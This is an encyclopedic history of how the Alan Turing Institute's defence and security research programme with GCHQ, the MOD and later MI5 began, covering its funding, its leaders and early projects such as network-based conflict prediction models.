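# Origins of the Alan Turing Institute's defence and security research programme

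## The Alan Turing Institute at its founding, 2013 to 2015

The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science, the use of statistics, computing and mathematics to learn from large amounts of data. Five universities and a public research funder set it up in 2015 at the British Library in London. In June 2017 the institute announced a research partnership with the British state's intelligence and defence bodies. Mark Briers led the work, which became the institute's defence and security programme. By December 2026 defence and national security had become the main focus of the whole institute.

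Three government bodies recur in this history. GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters) is the UK's signals intelligence and information security agency. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) runs the armed forces, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is its research agency. None of them was a founder of the institute, and the idea for it came from an argument about skills and economic growth.

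### The case for a national centre

The institute goes back to *The Age of Algorithms*, a letter dated 7 June 2013 from the Council for Science and Technology to the Prime Minister. The council is a group of experts that advises the Prime Minister. Dame Nancy Rothwell and Sir Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, signed the letter as the council's co-chairs.

The council argued that the world's stock of data would grow more than tenfold in five years, and that most of it would be speech, text, email and video, which do not fit neatly into the rows of a database. Using it would require better algorithms, meaning sets of instructions and calculations for analysing and managing a process, and people able to write them. Britain had strong university departments in the field but too few trained people. The methods could also be applied in very different fields; for example,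 techniques for monitoring Formula One cars could help to monitor very sick children. No single department or industry could therefore take charge of the subject, which is why the council wrote to the Prime Minister.

Five of the council's six recommendations dealt with education. They covered computer science teachers, the content of mathematics courses after 16, a new computer literacy campaign, university courses in data science, and a check after about three years on how universities and business had responded. The sixth was for a national centre for advanced research in algorithms and the application of data science. The council suggested calling it the "Alan Turing Centre", after the mathematician and wartime codebreaker. The government already supported the Open Data Institute and the Connected Digital Economy Catapult, which helped start-up companies, and the Hartree Centre, which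 put high-performance computing to practical use, but the council found no place where industry, universities and the public sector worked together on the algorithms themselves.

The centre would do research, build networks between universities, public services and business, and bring industrial and academic researchers together to work on practical problems. It would also advise policymakers, train senior managers and attract leading people from abroad. The intended users therefore included public bodies. Defence and intelligence were not listed, although the argument that the methods were versatile applied to them as much as to medicine. The copy list is consistent with that omission. Walport and Rothwell sent copies to the Deputy Prime Minister, the Chancellor, the ministers for business, education and science, and a few others at the centre of government, but to nobody who ran the MOD,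 the Home Office or the Foreign Office, whose minister is responsible for GCHQ.

The Government Office for Science then worked up a plan and a budget bid, and talked to academics and business leaders about it, according to the government's own later account, *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026). (That account credits the letter with twelve recommendations, which is twice the number in the letter.)

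George Osborne, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the institute in his Budget of 19 March 2014. *Plans for world class research centre in the UK* (2014) set out government funding of £42 million over five years. The money was part of a £222 million package for science; the Royal Society (2014) listed the other items as doctoral training centres, cell therapy manufacturing and a graphene centre. The stated purpose was commercial. The government cited an estimate that big data could be worth £216 billion to the economy and create 58,000 jobs before 2017, and a Treasury spokesman quoted in Silicon UK's *Osborne Announces £42m Alan Turing Institute For Big Data* (2014) hoped the work would give British companies an advantage. The government expected the institute to work with the Open Data Institute, the Catapult centres, the Hartree Centre and ARCHER, the national supercomputer for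 research, but named no defence or security body.

### Founders and money

Osborne had announced the institute without saying who would run it. BBC News' *Alan Turing Institute to be set up to research big data* reported that universities and others could bid for the money. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of British research in those fields, ran the competition. On 28 January 2015 Vince Cable, the Business Secretary, named the winners: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Warwick. EPSRC joined them as the sixth founding member.

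The five universities each put in £5 million on top of the government's £42 million, according to the University of Cambridge. This brought the total to £67 million. EPSRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2015-16* (2016) also lists the £42 million, as a single award to the institute. Spread evenly over five years, the award came to £8.4 million a year, a little under one per cent of the roughly £900 million that EPSRC was investing annually. EPSRC recorded spending of only £2.75 million on the institute in the first financial year.

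Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute gets down to work* reported that the founders announced their joint venture in March 2015 and finalised the agreement in July. The institute began operations on 22 July. Jo Johnson, by then the science minister, formally launched it on 11 November.

### Legal form, purpose and leaders

The institute is a joint venture set up as a company limited by guarantee, and it is also a registered charity. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. They promise a fixed sum towards its debts if it fails, and they take no profits from it. A board of trustees governs the institute under its articles of association and the founders' joint venture agreement.

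An independent panel that examined the institute in 2023 found that that agreement drew the board into operational decisions and let any one trustee veto them (EPSRC, *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute*, 2024). The panel thought the arrangement was slow and favoured the founding universities too much. At least on paper, one trustee could also have stopped any partnership that came to the board for a decision.

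EPSRC provided most of the institute's funding but did not own it. In its 2015-16 accounts, EPSRC said it no longer treated the institute as a subsidiary, because it did not control the institute and had no right to the charity's net assets. It had handed over formal accounting responsibilities in January 2016. The two organisations remained close, and three members of EPSRC's governing council that year were also on the institute's staff or governing body. Because of the institute's legal position, ministers could not order it to take up a subject and had to rely on persuasion and the terms of public grants.

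The charity's purpose is narrower than its members' ambitions were. OpenCharities' *The Alan Turing Institute*, a copy of the institute's details in the charity register, gives its registration date as 6 July 2015 and its object as furthering "education for the public benefit", especially by doing research in the data sciences, sharing the knowledge and engaging the public with the subject. The object does not list permitted customers or fields of application, so it neither provides for defence research nor rules it out. Any defence research would still have to serve that object, because a charity may spend its resources only on its objects, and charity law ordinarily counts research as education only if useful results reach the public. Research on methods that the institute could publish would meet this requirement fairly easily, but secret work for the sole use of one agency would be harder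 to justify.

Howard Covington became chair in April 2015. Andrew Blake, the first director, arrived in October from Microsoft Research UK, where he had run the laboratory. His field was computer vision, which extracts information from images. Blake presented the institute as an independent body with strategic links to commerce and industry, and Covington was already in talks with several companies that were expected to become strategic partners. Sir Alan Wilson later became chief executive, with Blake as research director. Wilson was one of the outside specialists whom the Council for Science and Technology had thanked for advice on its 2013 letter. Adrian Smith took over as director and chief executive in 2018.

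### How a strategic partnership worked

The founding money paid for the institute and general research. For larger programmes on particular subjects, the institute looked to strategic partners, outside organisations that agree a long-term research programme with the institute and help pay for the work. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) later said these arrangements were meant to connect academic work with practical problems in business and government.

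The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity concerned with the safety of engineered structures and machines, came first. It offered £10 million in December 2014, according to Computer Weekly's *Lloyd’s Register Foundation grants £10m to Alan Turing Institute*. The government had only just chosen the British Library as the headquarters and had not yet named the universities. The sum was twice what any one university would contribute. The Foundation described itself in its review of the year as a "founding partner", though the institute reserves that title for the universities and EPSRC.

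One aim of the new five-year programme in "data-centric engineering" was to carry out the recommendations of a review the Foundation had published in 2014 on how big data might change the design, manufacture and maintenance of engineered things. In 2016 the institute advertised for a "strategic partner director" to run the programme. The Lloyd's Register Foundation (2016) described the post as the programme's academic lead and public face, accountable to both the institute and the Foundation. This gave the Foundation a continuing say in the work after it had handed over the grant.

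In the programme's first call for collaborators, researchers already at the institute led the applications but could bring in people from universities, companies and research bodies anywhere in the world, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's invitation. Mark Girolami, a statistician at Imperial College London, led the programme. It was run from the institute, with part of the money going to Imperial to hire researchers, according to Dunning, in *Data set to improve engineering through new £10m programme*. Imperial was not one of the five founders, so a partner's money could extend the institute's work beyond its own members. The programme's subjects ranged from aeroplane safety to bridge stability. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Data-Centric Engineering programme* now gives the grant as £16.5 million and the end date as 2032.

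In November 2015 the American chipmaker Intel agreed a different sort of partnership, on high-performance computing and data analysis. The University of Warwick's *The Alan Turing Institute and Intel to form Strategic Partnership* sets out the terms. The two sides would share the cost of research fellows and software engineers and train doctoral students. Intel would also station a team of hardware designers at the institute so that new algorithms could influence the design of its future processors. The partners did not publish the deal's value. Intel's return was easier to see than the Foundation's, because Intel would have its own engineers in the building during the research and could use the results in its products.

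Part of the institute's appeal to outside organisations was convenience. Some of the industrial and foreign partners whom the 2023 panel interviewed likened it to a "one-stop shop" for reaching academics at several universities. A government agency short of specialists in machine learning or statistics had much the same reason to be interested, and the Cambridge announcement of 2015 had said that the institute would seek partners in both business and government.

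### Defence and security in the founding documents

The plans of 2013 and 2014 gave defence no role, and the public case for the institute mentioned security only in passing. When Cable named the universities in January 2015, EPSRC's chief executive, Philip Nelson, gave one example of what the institute might do with big data, "the ability to improve online security" (University of Cambridge, *Cambridge announced as one of five key partners*). Cable cited Turing's part in breaking wartime codes as a reason for the choice of name. The University of Edinburgh's *Scottish scientists join UK effort to get the measure of big data* (2015) gives a longer list of aims, which includes scientific discovery, business, health, infrastructure and the environment but not defence or security. By mid-2016 EPSRC was listing security among the areas where big data offered opportunities, after infrastructure,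 cities, manufacturing and healthcare.

The institute had some relevant expertise. The researchers Warwick sent there in 2015 included members of its Cyber Security Centre, and the charity register's description of the institute's activities, which is separate from its legal object, lists cyber-security among the core areas of research. But cyber-security is as much a civilian concern as a military one, and banks and hospitals need it too. These references are therefore poor evidence that anyone founded the institute to serve the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

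The silence about defence is weak evidence that no defence work was planned. Ministers selling a new research institute to universities and business had little reason to dwell on intelligence work, even if they expected some. The institute announced a research partnership with GCHQ in August 2015, within weeks of opening and alongside confirmation of the Lloyd's Register Foundation's grant, so they had presumably been talking before the institute formally existed.

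## From the GCHQ agreement of 2015 to the launch of the programme in 2017

On 4 August 2015, GCHQ and the institute announced an agreement in principle to cooperate on research and training. They named no projects or budget, and the institute had not yet begun any research of its own. On 28 June 2017, the institute announced a programme with a director, a set of subjects and the MOD as a partner.

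### The agreement in principle, August 2015

GCHQ (2015) said that under the agreement, the agency and the institute would work with "the wider national security community" to benefit British research in data science. They would cooperate on training and research into methods of analysing data "that may be applied in open access and commercial environments". GCHQ added that both organisations wanted to inform policy, spread good practice and encourage new ways of using big data.

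The statement's only limit on the research was its reference to open access and commercial environments, terms that GCHQ did not define. "Open access" apparently meant places where people work with openly available data, as opposed to companies that work with their own, although the term usually describes research papers that are free to read. On that reading, the partners would study methods that had some use outside secret work, such as finding unusual behaviour on a bank's computer network, but not tools that made sense only for intercepted communications.

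The limit applied to the kind of method but left GCHQ free to decide what to do with the results. A statistical technique for picking out unusual events works in much the same way on a bank's records as on an intelligence agency's. GCHQ could therefore gain from entirely open research, which the institute could publish and which suited its charitable object. GCHQ did not give a reason for the limit, so it is unclear whether the charity's position influenced it.

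Robert Hannigan, GCHQ's director, gave several reasons for the partnership, which Scientific Computing World's *The Alan Turing Institute signals progress for HPC* (2015) quoted. He thought a data science institute was a fitting tribute to Turing, who had worked for GCHQ's wartime codebreaking predecessor at Bletchley Park. He also wanted researchers at GCHQ and elsewhere in national security and defence to work with the best specialists in the field, and to have a chance to share and develop their own techniques across many sectors.

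Hannigan expected all this to help with the government's National Cyber Security Strategy. According to ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research*, the strategy's challenges included building up British skills, resisting attacks by foreign states and reducing online crime. The emphasis on skills fits the training element of the agreement. It also fits the 2013 case for a national centre, since an agency that hires mathematicians and computer scientists had as much reason as any company to want more of them.

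The MOD was not a party to the 2015 agreement, but Hannigan was already saying that the agreement would benefit researchers from "national security and defence in the public sector". The MOD's arrival in 2017 was therefore not a great change of direction, at least from GCHQ's point of view.

Howard Covington, the institute's chair, described the agreement in broader terms, saying that GCHQ would support joint research on scientific questions that interested both sides, "across a broad spectrum of possible applications". He did not say whether "support" meant money, staff or problems to work on. He also praised GCHQ's commitment to supporting the next generation of data scientists.

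GCHQ's information security arm, CESG, was also to advise the institute on its policies and practices for data and information risk. The institute had good reason to want this advice, because it expected companies and public bodies to bring it problems, often with the related data. CESG already advised government departments on protecting their information. In 2016 it became part of the new National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to GCHQ.

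In the announcement as the University of Cambridge published it, Covington spoke of beginning "strategic relationships" with GCHQ and the Lloyd's Register Foundation. Covington put the institute's work with Cray, a maker of supercomputers, in a different group, with suppliers of infrastructure and services. GCHQ thus ranked with the institute's first large outside funder within weeks of the opening, although its agreement was still only in principle. (Scientific Computing World left out the words "in principle", which made the arrangement sound more settled than it was.)

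The timing may also have given GCHQ some influence. It became a partner before Andrew Blake, the first director, had arrived and before the institute had worked out its research agenda, which it planned to do that autumn through meetings with industry and workshops with scientists. In their remarks, neither Hannigan nor Covington named a subject that GCHQ wanted on the agenda, so it is unclear how far GCHQ shaped the institute's early choices.

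### The announcement of June 2017

Some cooperation with the MOD came before the formal partnership. Alan Wilson, the institute's chief executive, later quoted a Dstl employee's praise for a Data Study Group held in May 2017 (Wilson, in *Introducing The Alan Turing Institute*). Data Study Groups are week-long events at which researchers work on outside organisations' problems. The partnership became public a month after that event.

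On 28 June the institute announced that it would collaborate on data science research with GCHQ and the MOD, according to Research Professional News. The MOD would take part through Dstl, which employs scientists and pays for research, and Joint Forces Command, which then ran capabilities shared by the army, navy and air force, including intelligence and information systems. Joint Forces Command was more likely than Dstl to use the results.

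The main focus was to be the methods and techniques of data science. The institute named three other areas of joint interest:

- intelligent data systems
- securing cyberspace
- data privacy and trust

These headings are broad, and none refers to a weapon or a military operation. "Intelligent data systems" could cover almost any software that draws conclusions from data, and much of the list would have suited a bank or a hospital equally well. Privacy is relevant to GCHQ because the agency, which intercepts communications, is also responsible for helping others protect their information, as its advice to the institute showed.

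Since 2015, the MOD had joined, bringing in the armed forces and their research agency. The partners had also moved beyond an agreement in principle. The Ministry of Defence (2018) later wrote that it had signed a "Defence and Security Partnership" with the institute "in conjunction with GCHQ", but did not give the date of signing. The institute had also appointed Mark Briers as strategic programme director for defence and security, to lead both the research and the collaboration. Its programme with the Lloyd's Register Foundation similarly had its own director.

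It is harder to tell whether the partners kept the limit to open access and commercial environments. Research Professional News did not mention it, but its report is only a few sentences long and may have left it out. The emphasis on general methods was compatible with the limit, but the partners were soon describing the problems as military ones. Dstl's *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges* (February 2018) referred to "a number of defence challenges" on which Dstl was working with GCHQ and the institute. This does not prove that the partners had dropped the limit, since a method with commercial uses can also serve a defence purpose. But they no longer presented the work mainly in terms of its civilian uses, as GCHQ had in 2015.

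### Mark Briers

Briers came to the institute from defence research. He had worked in the defence and security sector for more than 16 years, directing research programmes in statistical data analysis and leading large teams, according to CogX's *Mark Briers*, a speaker's biography from a technology festival. The biography does not name his employers. He completed a doctorate at Cambridge in 2007, so he must have been working in the sector at the time. He had also held an industrial fellowship from the Royal Commission for the Exhibition of 1851, which supports research by people working in industry.

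His doctorate was on sequential Monte Carlo methods, which use a stream of imperfect measurements to estimate something that nobody can observe directly, such as the exact path of an aircraft. A computer keeps many guesses and moves each one forward according to a model of how aircraft fly. When a new measurement arrives, the computer copies the guesses that fit it and discards the rest.

Briers worked on two versions of the problem, called filtering and smoothing. Filtering estimates where the aircraft is now from the measurements so far. Smoothing uses later measurements to improve estimates of where it was earlier. Besides its military use, the same mathematics can track the spread of a disease or the volatility of a share price. His training therefore suited a programme that put general methods first and had defence bodies as partners.

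According to his biography, which dates from 2019 or later, Briers was also an honorary senior lecturer at Imperial College London, where he taught methods for large data sets and researched statistics for cyber-security. He sat on the council of the Royal Statistical Society and was an investigator on a large EPSRC grant for computational statistics in engineering and security.

Jacob (2019) reported in *Cranfield joins forces with The Alan Turing Institute* that the institute and Cranfield University had jointly appointed Briers professor of cyber-security in May 2019. He remained programme director and divided his time between the institute's headquarters and Cranfield's secure site at Shrivenham. The two organisations wanted to coordinate their research and teaching on artificial intelligence (AI) for defence and security. Cranfield was not one of the institute's founding universities,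 but it had long experience of defence work and could offer a secure place to do it.

According to the same biography, Briers was also co-chair of the Institute Programme Committee, which guided the scientific direction and research strategy of the whole institute. The head of the programme with GCHQ and the MOD therefore helped set priorities for research outside it, though there is no indication that he had this role when he was appointed in 2017.

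### What the programme was for

As reported by Research Professional News, the 2017 announcement described the topics the programme would cover but included little about how the partners hoped to use the results. The MOD was more specific in November 2018, in answer to a freedom of information request about whether it used algorithms, machine learning or AI.

The MOD mentioned three benefits of the partnership. The partnership was doing applied research in data science and AI. It also gave the MOD and GCHQ a way to train their staff, through formal courses and by placing research fellows at the institute. And it gave the MOD "a platform" from which to raise awareness of what the technologies could do, though the letter does not make clear whether the intended audience was inside the department or outside it.

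Training had been part of the 2015 agreement with GCHQ, and three years later it was still among the main benefits to the partners, with MOD staff now included. Placements had an advantage over a research contract, since people who had spent time at the institute could use what they had learned in work that the institute's own academics would never see. The phrase "applied research" suggests a more practical programme than the emphasis on methods in 2017 had implied, but this may reflect a difference in audience more than in substance, because a department asked how it uses AI will naturally talk about applications.

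The partnership was a fairly small part of what the MOD was doing, one of five initiatives listed in the letter. The others included the Royal Navy's own centre for data science and AI, a new AI laboratory at Dstl, and public competitions in which outsiders tried to solve the department's data problems. The MOD could get help from academics and companies in other ways, and evidently did not see the institute as its only route to the new technology.

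The institute later described the programme in grander terms. Its job notice, which the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery carried in October 2021, gave three aims: to help defence and national security agencies keep people safe, to protect the privacy and security of citizens, institutions and industry, and to help societies around the world benefit from new technology. The notice appeared four years after the launch, so these aims should not be assumed to be those of 2017. But its research directions were the fundamentals of data science, systems to support decisions, cyber-security and privacy technology, which correspond quite closely to the four areas of 2017.

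Later accounts may also mislead on ethics. In 2022, ITPro's *MI5 reveals it has been working with an AI non-profit* described the programme as having been launched "to ensure a safe, secure, and prosperous society", with its work including the application of AI ethics to defence projects. GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, another later publication, credited the institute and similar bodies with showing the agency how it might build and use AI more responsibly. The areas named in 2017 included nothing so explicit, and the nearest was data privacy and trust. A 2018 MOD letter discussed ethics at some length, but as a matter of the ministry's own rules. MOD data scientists had to complete an ethics workbook and a privacy risk assessment during the first phase of any project. The letter did not connect these checks with the institute.

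The emphasis on AI also partly developed later. The institute began with a remit for data science alone and added AI in 2017, the year the programme launched, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024). The June 2017 announcement was about data science. By the time of its letter, the MOD was referring to both, and by 2022 press reports of the programme were almost entirely about AI. Much of the underlying work, such as machine learning, could be called either.

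### The initial funding

Nothing GCHQ and the MOD published about the agreements makes clear how much they paid at the start. GCHQ's 2015 statement contained no figure. Research Professional News gave none in 2017, and the MOD's 2018 letter described what the department received without mentioning the cost. The MOD wrote that it was "investing heavily" in these technologies, referring to all its projects in the field.

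The announcement that introduced the partnership with GCHQ included the Lloyd's Register Foundation's £10 million but no figure for GCHQ. Secrecy may explain the difference, although Intel and the institute did not publish the value of their deal either. There may also have been no sum to publish in August 2015, since GCHQ and the institute had agreed only in principle.

The programme had money to spend by early 2018. Wilson's slides from that time describe a project on predicting conflict as "funded by the defence and security programme". Strategic partners normally shared the cost, so GCHQ, the MOD or both were probably paying. They may also have contributed in other ways, such as by lending staff or supplying problems and data. Without the terms of the partnership, it is impossible to say how they divided the cost or whether the institute added its own money.

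### Whether MI5 took part from 2017

In 2022 the institute and MI5, the domestic security service, announced that they too had a partnership. Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, said that clues to threats were hidden in increasingly fragmented data and that the institute's expertise would help MI5 keep its use of AI up to date. MI5 was already using AI to sort through images that might show weapons, so that experts could concentrate on the most likely ones. It hoped that making the partnership public would allow it to work more closely with the institute and its academics.

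ITPro's headline on the announcement and the opening of The Stack's report both dated MI5's work with the institute to 2017. If they were right, the list of partners announced in June 2017 was incomplete, and a second intelligence agency had been involved for five years without the public knowing.

The articles provide little support for this. ITPro reported an "ongoing partnership" that formed part of a programme launched in 2017, but did not specify when MI5 joined the programme. The Stack wrote that MI5 and the institute had been working together "presumably since its establishment in 2017", so the date was the reporter's inference. UKAuthority's *MI5 and Alan Turing Institute unveil partnership* gave no starting date and reported only that the partnership tied in with the existing programme.

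MI5 is missing from the list of partners in the 2021 job notice, as it was from the 2017 announcement. This is fairly weak evidence that MI5 joined later, because a partner that wanted to stay secret would not have appeared on either list. The institute's annual report for 2023–24 is better evidence. It describes a strategic partnership with GCHQ, Dstl, the MOD "and more recently MI5". MI5's role was public by then, so the institute had no obvious reason to disguise the order in which the partners joined. "More recently" may refer to the announcement rather than the start of the work, but the natural reading is that MI5 joined after the others.

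MI5 could have had some contact with the programme before it became a partner. GCHQ's 2015 agreement was meant to involve the wider national security community, which includes MI5, and MI5 staff might have attended courses or seen results through GCHQ. That would be a much looser connection than the one in the headlines. MI5 most likely became a partner in its own right between the launch in 2017 and the announcement in 2022.

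## The first research and its place in the institute's agenda, 2017 to 2019

The programme's first publicly known projects were fairly small. Dstl set problems at Data Study Groups, and the programme paid for a model of where armed conflict occurs. By 2019 Briers was also describing work on statistics, cloud computing and Arabic text.

### Dstl's problems at the Data Study Groups

Companies already knew the format of the Data Study Groups. The Lloyd's Register Foundation (2016) had advertised a similar week at the institute with problems from six firms, including Shell, Airbus and National Grid.

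Dstl supplied two of the six problems at the Data Study Group of 22 to 26 May 2017, and HSBC, Siemens, Samsung and Thomson Reuters supplied the others. According to *Alan Turing Institute Data Study* (2017), a participant's account, one Dstl team looked for malicious attacks in records of internet traffic, and the other tried to identify places and landmarks to predict how likely an event was at a given location. The participant worked on the Thomson Reuters problem and reported no results for Dstl's. The Dstl employee whom Wilson quoted called the week "one of the best experiences" in eight years of dealing with outside suppliers.

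In February 2018, Dstl described a Data Study Group with about seventy researchers. Its problem for the event was whether machine learning could find vulnerabilities in program code, meaning mistakes that make a program less reliable or let an attacker in. Dstl did not date the event, but it was probably the one held from 11 to 15 December 2017. Morgan (2017), an early call for applicants, listed defence and security among the subjects and asked for people who knew about compilers or static program analysis, which is the checking of code without running it. Furner (2017), *Applications open for Alan Turing Institute Data Study Group*, then named four challenges, with one or two partners still to confirm. These were about extremism, news and global instability, demand for a satellite network, and food and climate, and none has an obvious use for compilers. The University of Leeds' *Dr Kaisa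 Hinkkainen attends Alan Turing Institute Data Study Group* put the final number at five, so the fifth could have been Dstl's.

Dstl gave no method or result for the code problem, and no report by the group is known. (The institute produced a final report on a later Dstl challenge, about a detector for anthrax and nerve agents, which Altmetric lists under February 2021.) Dstl expected to apply the results and to learn from them where it needed more help from the institute.

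A team at the American laboratory Draper was asking the same question. For *Automated software vulnerability detection with machine learning* (2018), the team collected hundreds of thousands of open-source functions, which are short sections of a program, in C and C++. They labelled each function using a static analyser and trained models to recognise the patterns. Models using the source code did better than models using the by-products of turning it into a finished program. One weakness is that the models also learn from the analyser's mistakes.

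Organisations other than the programme's partners also set security problems at these events. The Cabinet Office set the one on extremism in December 2017. According to the Dutch statistical society (VVSOR, 2018), statisticians at Imperial College London set one a year later on protecting companies' networks, alongside a Dstl problem on how cells respond to hazardous materials.

### A model of where conflict occurs

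The best-documented early project is the conflict model that the programme funded. Weisi Guo, an engineer at the University of Warwick who also worked at the institute, developed it with Alan Wilson.

The University of Warwick's *Predicting conflict using global urban analytics* sets out what Guo and Wilson hoped to offer defence users. They wanted to identify future conflict areas automatically, from whole regions down to parts of a city, so that analysts could concentrate on them. This was meant to make the work more consistent and less expensive. They also wanted to turn network theory into "military actionable tasks". This phrase is much more openly military than the headings of June 2017, although the project was supposed to complement one of them, "intelligent data systems".

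Before the programme began, Guo, Lu and colleagues had already looked for a connection between violence and a city's position among other cities, in *The Spatial Ecology of War and Peace* (2016). Wilson was not an author. The study used open data on 7,322 towns and cities and treated each as a node, or point, in a network. Two cities are linked if they are within 500 kilometres of each other and the route between them includes no sea crossing longer than 50 kilometres. The expected traffic on a link is the product of the two populations divided by the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the traffic to a quarter.

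Guo and colleagues then calculated each city's degree, which is the number of links it has, and its betweenness, which is the number of shortest routes between other cities that pass through it. In the main analysis, a link with more traffic counted as shorter, so routes tended to go through large cities. They divided betweenness by degree to get what they called strategic centrality, which is high for a city that has few links but lies on many of the shortest routes.

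In an invented example, seven towns are joined by links of the same length. A, B and C are all linked to one another, and so are E, F and G. D lies between the two groups and is linked only to C and E.

| Town | Degree | Betweenness | Strategic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, F and G (each) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C and E (each) | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |

Every route from one group to the other passes through D, so it connects 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of towns. C is on the routes from A and B to D, E, F and G, so it connects 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. A has as many links as D but is not on the route between any two other towns.

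If an eighth town, H, is added with links to C, D and E, then D and H share the nine routes, so each has a betweenness of 4.5. D now has three links, and its strategic centrality falls from 4.5 to 1.5. Guo and colleagues inferred from this kind of calculation that new cities around a bottleneck would make it less vulnerable to conflict.

To test the connection with violence, they used records of more than 30,000 terrorist and insurgent attacks from 2002 to 2014 and about 150 conventional battles. Because fighting spreads over an area, they added up the figures for all the cities within 500 kilometres of each city. Areas with a betweenness above ten million had a more than 70 per cent chance of having over 100 attacks. Among the 250 most populous areas, strategic centrality accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the number of attacks, measured on a logarithmic scale. In a separate comparison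 with measures such as income, inequality and democracy, it accounted for 51 per cent, and no other measure accounted for more than 13 per cent. In the paper's abstract, they give only the 82 per cent figure and attribute it to betweenness alone.

The areas also overlap. Two cities 100 kilometres apart share most of their surroundings and therefore most of their attacks, so the 250 areas provide far fewer than 250 independent pieces of evidence.

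Guo and colleagues suspected that bottlenecks lie between cultural blocs, where rival influences meet. In a simulation, they gave each city a random culture and let it adopt its neighbours' cultures. Clusters of cities soon settled on one culture, while cities in between kept switching, and those that switched most tended to have high betweenness. The simulation showed that this explanation was possible, but they acknowledged that their statistics did not prove causation and that other mechanisms might be at work. The advice about new cities depends on a causal link.

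The model's value as a forecast is harder to judge. Guo and colleagues reported that 74 per cent of terrorist attacks in 2016 took place within 50 kilometres of a city with high betweenness. But attacks often recur in the same places, and the figure means little unless we know how much of the world's population lives that close to such a city. The researchers also identified parts of Saudi Arabia, Iran, Turkey and south-western China that had fewer attacks than the model predicted. They took the difference as a sign of future risk, but the model could equally have been wrong about those places.

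### Predicting changes between war and peace

In *Nonlinear Dynamic Models of Conflict via Multiplexed Interaction Networks* (2019), Aquino, Guo and Wilson tried to predict when a place would change between peace and war. In their model, each city has a score, *x*, which tends towards 1 for peace or −1 for war. Left alone, the score changes at a rate of *x*(1 − *x*²), so a city at 0.5 drifts up towards peace and one at −0.5 drifts down towards war.

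Other cities can push a city's score across the middle. A neighbour at war pulls the city towards war, and most other neighbours pull it towards peace. The strength of the pull depends on the distance between the cities, whether their countries are allies, and how similar the countries are in religion. The alliance data was crude, since Aquino and colleagues treated two countries as hostile if they had no treaty and no arms trade.

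They counted a city as at war if more than 40 violent events occurred around it in a year. For each year from 2005 to 2016, they trained the model on earlier years and compared its predictions with what happened. On average, it classified 96 per cent of cities correctly. A simple linear regression, which estimated each year's violence from the previous year's, classified about 95 per cent correctly. Scores this high are easy to get because most cities stay at war or at peace from one year to the next.

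On cities that had changed, which were the more useful test, the model was right 55 per cent of the time and the regression 49 per cent. The model's results ranged from 27 per cent in 2008 to 83 per cent in 2016, and without 2016 its average lead shrinks from about six percentage points to three and a half. Even these figures may overstate how well it predicted change. A city counted as changed if it differed from the average of all the training years, so one that became violent in 2015 and stayed violent could count as a new conflict in 2016, when the model already had the 2015 data.

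Aquino and colleagues also altered parts of the model to see what had produced a prediction. For the Somali town of Buur Gaabo in 2008, changing Kenya from an enemy to an ally changed the prediction from war to peace. This shows only which assumptions the prediction depended on, although the researchers described it as tracing causes. Defence users would presumably care most about the changes. By 2019 the project was still far from the automatic identification that Guo and Wilson had hoped for.

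### Other topics in 2019

*Defence & Security at Turing* (2019), a University of Exeter notice for a talk by Briers that July, gives three more examples of the programme's research: security in the cloud, scalable MCMC and Arabic sentiment analysis. It does not name the researchers or describe any results.

Cloud security means protecting data and programs on computers that belong to someone else, usually a large company. Briers told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in November 2017 that very small firms could benefit from what Microsoft and Amazon spent on security (*Collated Oral Evidence Volume*).

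Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) estimates how probable different values of an unknown quantity are, such as the share of a network's traffic that is malicious. A computer starts with a guess and tries a slightly different one. If the new guess is more probable given the data, the computer moves to it. If it is only half as probable, the computer moves to it half the time. After many steps, the time spent at each value shows how probable that value is. Each step normally requires a pass through all the data, which is very slow for billions of records. Scalable versions reduce the work, for example by using a sample of the data at each step or dividing the data among several machines. This work is general statistics, close to the subject of Briers's doctorate.

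Sentiment analysis sorts text by the attitude it expresses, such as approval or hostility. Companies use it on customers' reviews. Arabic is difficult to sort this way because people often write online in dialects that differ considerably from the formal language. Of the three topics, Arabic sentiment analysis has the most obvious use in intelligence work, though the notice does not mention one.

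### The eight challenges

In his slides of early 2018, Wilson divided the institute's research into eight "challenges" and gave examples of work on each.

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Revolutionise healthcare | Analysis of cystic fibrosis patients' records |
| Deliver safer, smarter engineering | A 3D-printed bridge for Amsterdam, monitored as an experiment |
| Manage security in an insecure world | The conflict model |
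| Shine a light on the economy | Measuring flows of goods and services |
| Make machine decisions fair, transparent and ethical | Methods for finding bias in algorithms |
| Design computers for the next generation of algorithms | Recognising cancer cells, with Intel and Warwick |
| Supercharge research in science and humanities | Faster processing of data from Diamond Light Source, a research facility |
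| Foster government innovation | A model of the UK's transport networks |

Security was thus one of eight subjects, and Wilson's only example of it was the conflict model. The engineering example came from the Lloyd's Register Foundation's programme and the computing example came from Intel's partnership, so defence had much the same place on the list as the interests of other strategic partners.

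Wilson also listed methods meant to serve all eight challenges, including statistics, machine learning and the modelling of complex systems. The conflict project, for example, used Wilson's earlier theory of how people and goods move between places, and the transport model in the last row likewise represented the country as a network of points and links.

### Artificial intelligence, new universities and new money

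AI was added to the institute's remit in 2017, after Dame Wendy Hall proposed a larger role for the institute in a review for the government. That October, David Barber told the Lords committee on the institute's behalf that it would be "delighted" to become the national institute for AI, but he thought this would take considerable restructuring and far more money. The institute relied on academics seconded from their universities, whereas companies had full-time teams of 40 or 50 people working on a single specialised subject. On 28 November Chris Hankin, a professor at Imperial, still referred to the institute's new role as a possibility, so the change probably came in the last weeks of the year, or at least was not yet widely known. Wilson's slides used the new description, "national institute for data science and artificial intelligence".

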